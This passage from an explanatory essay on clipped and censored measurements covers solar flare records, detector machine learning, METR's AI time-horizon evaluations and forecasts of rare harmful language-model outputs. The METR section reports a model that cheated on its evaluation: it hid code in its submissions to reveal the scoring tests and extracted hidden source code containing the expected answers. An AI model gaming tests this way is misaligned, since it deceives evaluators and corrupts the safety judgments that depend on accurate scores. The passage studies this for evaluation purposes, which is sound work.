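Before the reconstruction, some of the clipped flares could have been very large. *On the Power-Law Distributions of X-ray Fluxes from Solar Flares* (2016) extended a power law above the ceiling and predicted about 1,000 readings above X100 in 32 years. At one reading every three seconds, these would span about 3,000 seconds, roughly the length of one large flare. The paper concludes that such a flare "may hide in the saturated data". The largest rebuilt peak is X32 on the old scale, which makes this very unlikely.

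Hudson and colleagues then fitted the whole record on the corrected scale. From M1 to X3, the number of flares of each size falls as a power of the flux with exponent 1.973 ± 0.014. This exponent describes the density, so the tail index is one less, or 0.973. If X-ray flux is a fair measure of a flare's energy, a tail this heavy can't continue forever, because the average energy would be infinite.

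The power law does fail among the largest flares. Starting from the 609 flares of X1 or above, it predicts too many at every higher level:

| Corrected class | Flares observed | Flares the power law predicts |
|---|---|---|
| X3 or above | 174 | 208 |
| X10 or above | 37 | 64 |
| X30 or above | 4 | 22 |

The 2023 appendix lists 38 flares above X10, including a fifth one above X30, but the abstract of the published version, *The Greatest GOES Soft X-ray Flares*, gives 37 above X10.

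To describe the break, Hudson and colleagues multiplied the power law by an exponential decline. With this "tapered" curve, they estimate that a flare of X75 or more occurs about once in 100 years, with a range of X60 to X115. They estimate the 1,000-year flare at X110, with a range of X100 to X260. Without the break, if the power law continued unchanged from X1, the 100-year flare would be about X1,600.

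### How far the break depends on the rebuilt peaks

The shortfall of flares above X10 doesn't depend on the reconstructions. The lowest clipping ceiling, X11.6 on the old scale, is X16.6 on the corrected one, so every clipped flare counts as above X10 whatever its true size. If the power law's prediction of 64 such flares were exact, chance would produce the observed 37 or fewer in only about one record in 5,000. The prediction is uncertain, but even if the expected count were 60, a count that low would occur in only about one record in 1,000.

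The number of flares above X30 depends on the rebuilt sizes, but they can't remove the break. No unclipped flare reached X30, so even if all 12 clipped flares did, the total would be 12, compared with a predicted 22.

The estimates of rare flares are less certain. Replacing the tapered curve with a second, steeper power law above X10, fitted to the 38 listed flares, is a simple way to show this. There are several ways to include the clipped flares in this fit, such as the censored likelihood that also works for floods.

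| Treatment of the 12 clipped flares | Tail index above X10 | 100-year flare | 1,000-year flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling values taken as exact | 2.29 | X70 | X190 |
| Rebuilt peaks | 1.77 | X120 | X440 |
| Rebuilt peaks, raised to offset the 10% test error | 1.67 | X140 | X550 |
| Entered only as "above the ceiling" | 1.57 | X160 | X720 |

Every row has a tail index well above 0.973, so the break appears under all four treatments. Treating the ceilings as exact measurements exaggerates the break, as in the example of the recorder that stops at 10. The tail indices from the rebuilt peaks and the censored fit differ by less than the standard error of either, about 0.3.

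The choice of curve matters more than the treatment of the clipped flares. With the same rebuilt peaks, the 1,000-year flare is X110 on the tapered curve and X440 on the second power law. Hudson and colleagues say that there is no theoretical reason to prefer a particular shape, and that a broken power law would give distinctly different predictions over long periods. In a later summary, Hudson calls extrapolation "always an uncertain thing". Two earlier studies, which had not corrected the clipped flares, put the 1,000-year flare at X100 and X144. Hudson and colleagues find this reassuring, but those studies used much the same satellite record and also chose curves that bend downward, so the agreement is weak evidence about flares beyond the record.

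The flare that Richard Carrington saw in 1859 offers a partial check. It disturbed magnetic instruments near London. Hudson, Cliver and colleagues (2025), in *The X-ray class of the Carrington flare*, compared that disturbance with the effects of 39 modern flares and estimated the flare at X105 on the corrected scale, with a range of X81 to X146. If an X105 flare comes once in 1,000 years, as the tapered curve implies, the chance of at least one between 1859 and 2025 was about 15%. At X81, the flare would be close to the 100-year estimate, so its occurrence in that period would be unsurprising. The 1859 figure is an extrapolation, because the largest modern flare in the comparison was X25.8.

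Tree rings and ice cores preserve traces of a burst of solar particles in 774. The 2023 study cites an estimate of X400 ± 200 for the flare that caused it, while the tapered curve gives X180 for the largest flare in 10,000 years. The uncertainties overlap, and the estimate for 774 depends on a long chain of assumptions linking X-rays to particles and particles to the traces on Earth.

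## Particle detectors: training networks on saturated signals

Researchers rebuilt the clipped solar flares one at a time, partly by eye, but particle detectors record thousands or millions of pulses, so physicists increasingly use machine-learned models to interpret them. A model trained only on complete pulses may give wrong results for pulses with their tops missing, which the largest events are most likely to produce. Physicists call these pulses "saturated", whether the electronics clipped them or a light sensor responded less than proportionally to bright light.

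### Random ceilings at the Pierre Auger Observatory

The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina studies cosmic rays, energetic particles from space. A cosmic ray that hits the atmosphere sets off an air shower, a cascade of billions of secondary particles. About 1,660 water tanks, 1.5 km apart on a triangular grid, detect some of the particles that reach the ground. Each tank has three light sensors that record a signal every 25 nanoseconds.

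Physicists want to know how deep in the atmosphere a shower reaches its maximum size, because heavier nuclei produce showers that peak higher up. They express this depth as the mass of air above each square centimeter, which is about 875 g/cm² at ground level. Telescopes can observe the peak directly, but only on moonless nights, about 15% of the time. The tanks work almost continuously, but physicists have to infer the depth from their signals.

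A tank near the core (the center of the shower) can receive more light than its electronics can record. At 50 EeV (5 × 10^19 electronvolts), about half of all showers have a saturated tank. The largest signal a sensor can record varies between sensors and over time, because the observatory measures signals in multiples of what a single muon produces and updates this unit every minute.

The Pierre Auger Collaboration (2021), in *Deep-Learning based Reconstruction of the Shower Maximum Xmax using the Water-Cherenkov Detectors*, trained a neural network on 400,000 simulated showers of 1 to 160 EeV. The simulation produced complete pulses, which the software clipped during training. Each time it used a shower, it drew a random ceiling for each light sensor from a bell curve based on the ceilings in real data, so the network couldn't learn to recognize saturation by one fixed value. The software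 also blanked out random sensors and whole tanks. The network received a map of the missing tanks but not of the saturated ones.

A clipped pulse still has its beginning and its tail, and tanks farther from the core usually have complete pulses. This was apparently enough information for the network to estimate the depth. In simulated showers above 10 EeV, its average error was within 9 g/cm² for every type of nucleus. The standard deviation of its errors was 28 g/cm² for protons at the highest energies and less than 20 g/cm² for iron nuclei above 20 EeV. The network performed about as well on showers with saturated tanks as on those without. For comparison, the depth measured by the telescopes varies by about 40 g/cm² between showers of 10 EeV.

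The collaboration then compared the network with the telescopes on 3,109 real showers. The network's depths were 30 g/cm² too small on average, which the collaboration attributes mainly to simulations that don't describe the muons in real showers correctly. It corrected for this by adding 30 g/cm² to every result. After allowing for the telescopes' own errors, it found that the standard deviation of the network's errors was less than 25 g/cm² for showers above 20 EeV.

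Random ceilings protect a network only against changes in the ceiling. Every simulated tank had the same pulse shape for a single muon, but the real tanks' pulses became shorter as the tanks aged. The network's average depth estimate drifted by about 1 g/cm² per year until the collaboration corrected for it.

### Discarding showers that land near a tank

Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of the Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles*, applied the network to showers recorded from 2004 to 2018. The network's bias was larger when the core fell close to a tank, where saturation is common. Saturation may not be the only cause, because the next-nearest tanks are then all about 1.5 km from the core and fewer of them record the shower. They kept only showers whose core was between 350 and 1,000 m from the tank with the largest signal, which removed 24,436 of 125,828 showers,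 or 19%.

This rule shouldn't distort the mix of nuclei, because it depends on where the core landed, which is unrelated to the type of nucleus. Excluding every saturated shower would be riskier, because it would remove half the showers at 50 EeV but far fewer at low energies, and it might remove showers from some nuclei more often than others. The same distinction applies in hydrology between a gauge that closed for lack of money and one that a flood destroyed.

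The distance rule also leaves many saturated showers in the data. About 20% of the ground lies within 350 m of a tank. If 50 of every 100 showers at 50 EeV have a saturated tank, the rule removes about 20 of those 50, and roughly 30 of the remaining 80 showers are still saturated. The results for these showers depend on the training with random ceilings.

The telescope measurements end at about 50 EeV, but the network's results extend to 100 EeV. Abdul Halim and colleagues used the same offset, about 32 g/cm², at all energies. They could not rule out a small change with energy, because few high-energy showers had both kinds of measurement, and they included this possibility in their stated uncertainty.

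*Reconstruction of the depth of the shower maximum of air showers* (2025) adapts the network to a part of the array where tanks are 750 m apart, for showers of 0.1 to 3 EeV. Excluding showers that land within 350 m of a tank would remove almost four fifths of the showers there, although weaker showers have to land closer to a tank to saturate it.

### A separate class for saturated pulses

The LEGEND experiment looks for a hypothetical nuclear decay that would deposit about 2 MeV of energy in a germanium crystal. Its electronics can record pulses of up to 8 MeV, but energetic muons from the atmosphere can deposit more. These saturated events are background, so the physicists only need to recognize them, not measure their exact energy.

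Many of LEGEND's recorded pulses are electronic noise. León, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Powered Data Cleaning for LEGEND*, built a classifier to remove them:

1. A wavelet transform, which smooths and shortens a signal, reduces each pulse from 8,192 values to 256. The software then divides these values by the largest of them, ignoring signs.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts up to 10,000 pulses into about 100 groups by shape and picks a typical pulse for each group.
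3. A physicist inspects the typical pulses and gives each group a label, such as "Normal", "Saturation" or "Noise Trigger".
4. A support vector machine, which draws boundaries between labeled examples, learns these labels and applies them to the millions of other pulses.

The division in step 1 removes the pulse's height, so the classifier has to recognize saturation by shape, presumably the flat top. LEGEND keeps pulses labeled "Normal" or "Saturation" and rejects all others, including overlapping pulses and the sloping signals that follow a saturated event. Its labels keep muons separate from noise, whereas NASA's ozone software gave extreme and faulty values the same flag. A dedicated muon detector can then identify the muons.

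León and colleagues tested the classifier on 24 hours of data from a test stand in North Carolina. It rejected none of 23,659 saturated pulses, so the true rejection rate is probably below 0.013%. It also rejected 0.024% of 541,952 normal pulses, and every one it rejected had an energy below 150 keV. The researchers had selected these test pulses with older, hand-made rules, so the results don't cover saturated pulses that those rules miss.

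Labeling a pulse doesn't recover its true energy. In the energy spectrum from the test stand, the saturated muons form a broad peak around 6.5 MeV, although each deposited more than 8 MeV. The peak is probably below the 8 MeV ceiling because the software calculates energy by filtering the whole pulse, and clipping changes the pulse's shape. Anyone using the energies without the labels could mistake this peak for a real excess of events. A search for readings at exactly 8 MeV would miss the saturated events.

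The classifier must also give every pulse one of the labels it has learned. León and colleagues trained a second version on pulses from circuit boards that stood in for crystals. These boards never recorded a muon, so this version has no "Saturation" label. It would have to put a saturated pulse in another class, possibly one that the experiment rejects. A rare class can also be missing by chance. If one pulse in 10,000 is saturated, a random training sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. For the full experiment, León and colleagues recommend choosing training pulses evenly across the whole energy range.

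### Recovering lost charge from the shape of a pulse

A photomultiplier tube detects light by releasing electrons from a surface and multiplying them in stages. In bright light, the electrons crowd together and repel each other, which distorts the output pulse and reduces its total charge. The distortion can help estimate how much charge is missing.

Lee and Park (2023), in *Restoring the saturation response of a PMT using pulse-shape and artificial-neural-networks*, trained a network to use this clue. They pointed a 10-inch tube and a 2-inch tube at the same flashes of light. The small tube showed no saturation up to about 4,000 photoelectrons (the electrons that the light releases), so multiplying its reading by the ratio of the two tubes' sensitivities gave the charge that the large tube should have measured. The large tube's reading fell more than 1% short of that charge above about 300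 photoelectrons.

The network received 60 points along each pulse, scaled so that all pulses had the same area, and estimated a multiplier for the measured charge. Lee and Park applied it to pulses of 300 to about 4,000 photoelectrons. In a test on about 80,000 pulses from the same tube, the correction removed the bias, but the corrected charges scattered more widely than the uncorrected ones.

Lee and Park took the training factors from the average curve relating the shortfall to the measured charge. Anyone with that curve could look up the factor without a network. The test therefore shows that the shape of a pulse contains the necessary information, but not that the network does better than the curve. The network might be more useful if a tube's curve had changed since its calibration, but that would need a separate test.

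An earlier method estimates the total area of clipped pulses. In *Effective Dynamic Range in Measurements with Flash Analog-to-Digital Convertor*, Yue, Lai and colleagues averaged many complete pulses from a crystal detector to get a reference shape. They scaled this shape up on a computer, clipped the copies at the digitizer's ceiling, and recorded how the remaining area depended on the total area. The curve they fitted to these results converts the area of a clipped pulse into an estimate of its total area.

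The method works because a larger pulse stays at the ceiling for longer. Suppose a pulse jumps to Λ times the ceiling and then decays exponentially with time constant τ. It stays above the ceiling for a time τ ln Λ. With the ceiling as the unit of height,

clipped area = τ(1 + ln Λ), total area = τΛ.

For a signal that peaks at 14 times the ceiling, the clipped area is 3.64τ and the total area is 14τ. A 1% error in the clipped area causes an error of about 3.7% in the estimated total.

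Yue and colleagues first clipped complete pulses artificially at 100 on a scale that ends at 255, and the average error of the corrected areas was below 0.5%. These pulses were at most 2.55 times as high as the artificial ceiling. To test larger pulses, they raised the voltage of the light sensor until pulses from 662 keV gamma rays reached 14 times the real ceiling, while those from 32 keV radiation stayed below it. The corrected pulses had the right ratio to the 32 keV pulses, but the width of the 662 keV peak grew from about 9% to 16% of its energy.

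The correction works as long as more than 2% of the recording time is below the ceiling. Fitting a curve to the unclipped part, as Hudson did for solar flares, was unstable and began to fail when that part made up less than 74% of the recording.

The voltage test enlarged pulses without changing their energy, so it doesn't show whether more energetic particles produce pulses of the same shape. Pulses from alpha particles decay faster than those from gamma rays, so Yue and colleagues had to calculate a separate curve for each. Small differences in shape can cause large errors. In the simplified formula, if a pulse at 14 times the ceiling has a decay time 10% shorter than the reference, the estimated total is 23% too low.

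### How each treatment fails beyond its training range

A network that estimates size usually learns by minimizing its average squared error. If several true sizes could have produced the same input, predicting their average minimizes this error. Abdul Halim and colleagues note that such networks tend to predict values close to the mean when the input contains too little information.

In the earlier example, with a tail index of 2 and a ceiling of 10, events above the ceiling average 20, so a network that receives only a clipped peak should output 20. If the simulated training events go no higher than 30, those above 10 average 15, and the network outputs 15 for every clipped event.

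The table gives the result for an event with a true size of 100. The reconstruction assumes an exponential pulse whose decay time may differ from the reference by 10%.

| Treatment | Estimate for an event of size 100 | Error beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Drop saturated events | None | Misses the event |
| Pass the clipped value | 10 | Too low |
| Add a saturation flag | 15 | Too low for the largest events, too high for those just above the ceiling |
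| Simulate saturation in training | 15 from the peak alone, probably higher if the tail or other sensors help | Usually too low |
| Reconstruct the pulse first | 72 to 139 | Too low or too high, depending on the shape |

Reconstruction is the only one of these treatments designed to estimate events larger than any in the training data, but it works only if the whole pulse is recorded and pulses keep the same shape as they grow. Simulated saturation is better suited to an array like Auger's, where other sensors also record the event. A saturation flag helps only if the training data include flagged events with known outcomes. The flag is still worth keeping after reconstruction because it marks the estimates that depend on an assumed pulse shape.

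An anomaly detector that scores how much an event differs from its training data makes different errors. If that data had no saturated pulses, the detector will probably raise an alarm for every saturated pulse, including harmless ones. If the data had many, the detector may treat saturation as normal and miss an unusual event among the saturated ones. A separate threshold for saturated events can limit the false alarms, but setting it requires enough harmless saturated events. If one harmless event in 1,000 saturates, the operator has to record about 299,000 events to collect the 299 needed for a 1% false alarm rate.

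## AI capability tests that run out of hard tasks: METR's time horizon

A test can't measure ability beyond the level its hardest tasks require. If an AI model solves nearly all of those tasks, its result is censored, like a flood known only to exceed a certain discharge.

In 2026, the tests behind the time horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress, ran out of hard tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the time horizon to rate each model by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete. METR has also used the measure to judge whether new models pose serious risks.

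### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times. A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

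As METR (2026) sets out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the fit assumes that a model's chance of success on a task of length *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

METR finds *h* and β for each model by maximum likelihood. At t = h the chance is 50%, so *h* is the "50% time horizon". The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In log-odds the curve is a straight line,

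ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t),

and the horizon is the length at which this line crosses zero.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 12 hours.

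### The effect of one more solved task

Suppose a suite has 20 tasks of 1 hour and 5 tasks of 16 hours, and a model attempts each task once. With only two lengths, the fitted line passes through both observed success rates. If the model solves 18 short tasks and 1 long one, the log-odds are ln(18/2) = 2.20 and ln(1/4) = −1.39. The line crosses zero 61% of the way from ln 1 to ln 16, which gives a horizon of 5.5 hours.

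| Long tasks solved (of 5) | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 hours |
| 2 | 10.4 hours |
| 3 | 30 hours |
| 4 | 1,830 hours |
| 5 | None, because the line never falls to zero |

The second solved task adds 5 hours to the estimate, and the fourth adds 1,800. Once the model solves more than half of the long tasks, the line crosses zero beyond the longest task, and where it crosses depends on the small difference between two success rates.

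The easy tasks then have a large effect on the estimate too. If the model solves 4 long tasks and 19 short ones instead of 18, the line gets steeper and the estimated horizon drops from 1,830 hours to 189, even though the model did better.

More attempts at the same tasks would make the estimate only slightly more precise, because repeated attempts often give the same result. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The precision therefore depends mainly on how many long tasks the suite has.

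### The end of the suite

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take 8 hours or more, and only 5 of those 31 have times from people who completed them (METR, 2026). Five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. By February, METR's progress report (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated".

The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

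The data support a lower bound of 8.5 hours, where the interval starts, although "at least 16 hours" is easy to read as a firm lower bound. Using one attempt at each of these five tasks alone, a model would have to solve all five to show with 95% confidence that its horizon exceeds 16 hours. If its true success rate on 16-hour tasks were 50%, it would solve all five with a probability of 1/32, or 3%, but at least four with a probability of 19%.

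Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite has run out of hard tasks only for people who accept 50% success. At 80%, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and METR's figures imply about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, well within the suite's range. The 80% horizon is therefore useful for tracking progress in reliability, but less useful for assessing a danger that needs only one success in several attempts. It also depends on the fitted curve, and METR found that reasonable alternatives could double it.

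### The correction of March 2026

METR's fit originally included a penalty on steep slopes. The software maximized

C × (log-likelihood) − β²,

with C set to 10. Statisticians often add such penalties, called regularization, to keep a fit from reaching extreme values. Here the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. On 3 March 2026 METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

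The size of the effect depends on where the data are. Suppose a model has a well-measured success rate of 75% on 2-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks near its horizon. Extending the line from that point gives

h = 2 × 3^(1/β),

which is 9.6 hours if β is 0.7 and 12.5 hours if β is 0.6. For weak models most of the evidence comes from tasks beyond the horizon, so a shallow curve puts the horizon too low instead.

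Removing the penalty corrected a mistake, but other choices that METR considers reasonable change the result by more. These are its estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, with one artificial case in the second row:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected fit, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
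| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The second row shows the same effect as the nineteenth short task in the example. The third row leaves out tasks whose text is public, which a developer might have used in training. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

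The last two rows allow for errors in the estimated task lengths. The longest tasks in a list of noisy estimates are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. METR treats the results as rough.

The human times also leave out some extremes. METR averages only successful attempts, so a person who gives up after six hours is not counted, even though that person would have needed longer. When the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. There is also an error in the opposite direction, because METR's professionals lack the background knowledge of someone doing the same work in their own job, which makes the recorded times too long.

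The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not affect it. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, that could bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

METR also compared curves by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and a version with the same slope for every model did best. This is a good way to choose a curve for the task lengths in the suite, but it can't check the curve beyond 30 hours, just as a clipped record can't distinguish two distributions that differ only above the ceiling. The relation between length and difficulty isn't constant even within the suite. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*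 (Fithian, 2026) finds that difficulty for AI models barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in length from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Runs in which the model cheated

The estimates above assume that METR knows whether each attempt succeeded. This assumption failed when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

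| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Similar treatment of a clipped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Enter the lowest possible value |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Delete the reading |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | Not given | Enter the highest possible value |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Near the ceiling, a few runs can cause a spread this large. In the example with 25 tasks, suppose the model solves 18 short tasks and one long one, fails two long ones and cheats on the other two. The horizon is 5.5 hours if the cheating runs count as failures, 8.2 hours if they are left out and 30 hours if they count as successes.

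Cheating runs differ from clipped readings in two ways. An analyst knows that a clipped reading is too low, but not whether a cheating run would have succeeded if Sol had kept to the rules. Deleting clipped readings makes an estimate too low, while deleting the cheating runs raised Sol's horizon from 11.3 hours to 71. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't solve honestly, the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is.

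Counting every cheating run as a failure doesn't guarantee the lowest estimate of the time horizon, because extra failures on short tasks flatten the curve and can raise the estimate.

An instrument clips a reading because of its size, whereas METR believes that cheating also depends on a model's propensities and on the wording of the prompts and tasks. A change in wording could therefore change the horizon even if the model's ability stayed the same. METR's rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for judging whether a model can do honest software work. But cheating can require skill, and extracting hidden source code is evidence that a model could get past security restrictions. METR published all three figures, so readers can choose the one that suits their question.

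### Longer tasks and other measures

In November 2026 METR published a new round of evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

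Adding longer tasks postpones the problem. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that since that paper they had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months. Tasks ten times as long would stay hard enough for almost two more years at the first rate and about one more year at the second. Timing one person on a 160-hour task takes four working weeks, so METR will probably have to estimate more of the task lengths instead of measuring them. In the older suite, about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

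Models still fail at tasks that need judgment, but these failures don't put an upper limit on the programming horizon. A model that can't design a useful evaluation might still complete a 100-hour programming task.

Models still fail many ordinary research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take 4 to 8 hours. The October rates would put the 50% time horizon at only about 2 hours. OpenAI made these estimates itself, and its tasks differ from METR's, so the two horizons aren't comparable. OpenAI's success rates are far below the ceiling, which makes further changes easier to detect.

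### When a safety decision depends on a threshold

To conclude that a model is below a dangerous level, an evaluator needs an upper bound on its ability. METR had one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, all well within the task lengths its suite covered. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

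For Sol, the upper end was either 40 or 11,400 hours, depending on how the cheating runs were treated. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and that it was below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. They may well be right, but a trend can't rule out a sudden jump, and detecting jumps is one reason to test each new model.

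Near the ceiling, a lower bound describes the evidence better than a single estimate. For Claude Mythos Preview, evaluators would report "at least 8.5 hours, with no reliable upper limit". That would trigger any safeguard that applies from, say, 8 hours, but a developer couldn't use it to justify skipping one that applies from 40 hours. As with the tsunami warnings, the cautious course is to act on the largest plausible value. However, every model near the ceiling would then need the strictest safeguards, even if it were only slightly better than its predecessor. Evaluators can reduce this problem by adding harder tasks before they need them.

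Some thresholds depend on other measures. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has committed to stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its models had not reached this point. METR examined the claim with access to internal data, using an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

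The index provided an upper limit, but the interval includes the threshold of 2. Rodriguez adds that METR attributes only about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

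## Forecasting harmful outputs too rare to appear in testing

A safety test can also miss the extremes because it is too small. Before releasing a language model, a company may try a thousand harmful requests and get a refusal every time. After release, the model may answer billions of queries a day, and a failure that happens once in a million queries would occur thousands of times a day.

Researchers estimate the rates of harmful outputs too rare to appear in testing in two main ways. They extrapolate from near-failures in the test, or they alter the model so that it fails often and then correct for the alteration. Either estimate can be far too low if part of the danger is missing from the data.

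### Elicitation probabilities

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query can get 999 refusals and then dangerous instructions on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, calls the chance that a query produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. This probability shows how close a query came to producing a harmful output, which a pass-or-fail test of one output can't show.

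Measuring this probability by sampling takes many outputs per query. In most of their experiments, the researchers used a substitute, the probability that the model gives to one fixed harmful sentence or to a keyword in it. The model computes this number in a single pass, even when it is too small for sampling to detect.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each of the *m* test queries.
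2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with its rank divided by *m*, the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, by least squares.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where *n* is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The double logarithm keeps every forecast between 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5 have scores of −1.93 and 0.37. Fitting the line is a form of peaks over threshold with the shape parameter fixed at zero. Jones and colleagues justify fixing the shape partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training, and they suggest that later work also test other shapes.

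The same line gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. It also helps to estimate the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A million queries with a one-in-a-million probability each give an aggregate risk of 63%, although none of them is dangerous alone.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

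Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers took test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As in an artificial clipping test, they could compare each forecast with extremes they had already measured. They also tried a log-normal fit, which uses all the scores instead of only the ten highest.

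| Result | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of queries above a set level, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error for aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. But 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the others must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These misses were mostly on tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Larger test sets improved the line's forecasts much more than those of the log-normal fit, probably because the ten highest of 1,000 scores lie further into the tail than the ten highest of 100.

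In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 powers of ten, but the test excluded questions for which sampling found no harmful outputs.

Another experiment measured how often Claude chose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. The average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no test prompt made the bad answer the more likely one, and on those questions the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18, respectively.

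All these experiments drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, but real attackers adapt their queries, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated deployments were also at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sets. On the logarithmic scale of the fit, going from 1,000 queries to a billion is three times as far as going from 1,000 to 90,000.

### When the worst queries are missing

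An example with a known answer shows how much the forecast depends on a few queries. Suppose that one query in *n* has a score above

ψ = −3 + 0.25 ln n.

The worst of 1,000 queries then has an elicitation probability of about 2.8%, and the worst of 100,000 about 32%. We assume the 1,000 test scores lie exactly on this line, to exclude random variation.

Now remove the ten worst test queries. A filter may have blocked them, or the testers may never have thought of them. The query that was eleventh, with a score of −1.873, becomes the first of 990. The one that was twentieth, with a score of −2.022, becomes the tenth. A line through these two points has a slope of 0.149/ln 10 = 0.065 instead of 0.25. At 100,000 queries it gives

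ψ = −1.873 + 0.065 × ln(100,000/990) = −1.573,

or a probability of 0.8%, which is 40 times too low. The least-squares fit to all ten remaining scores has a slope of 0.070 and forecasts 1.0%. Losing fewer queries also does considerable damage:

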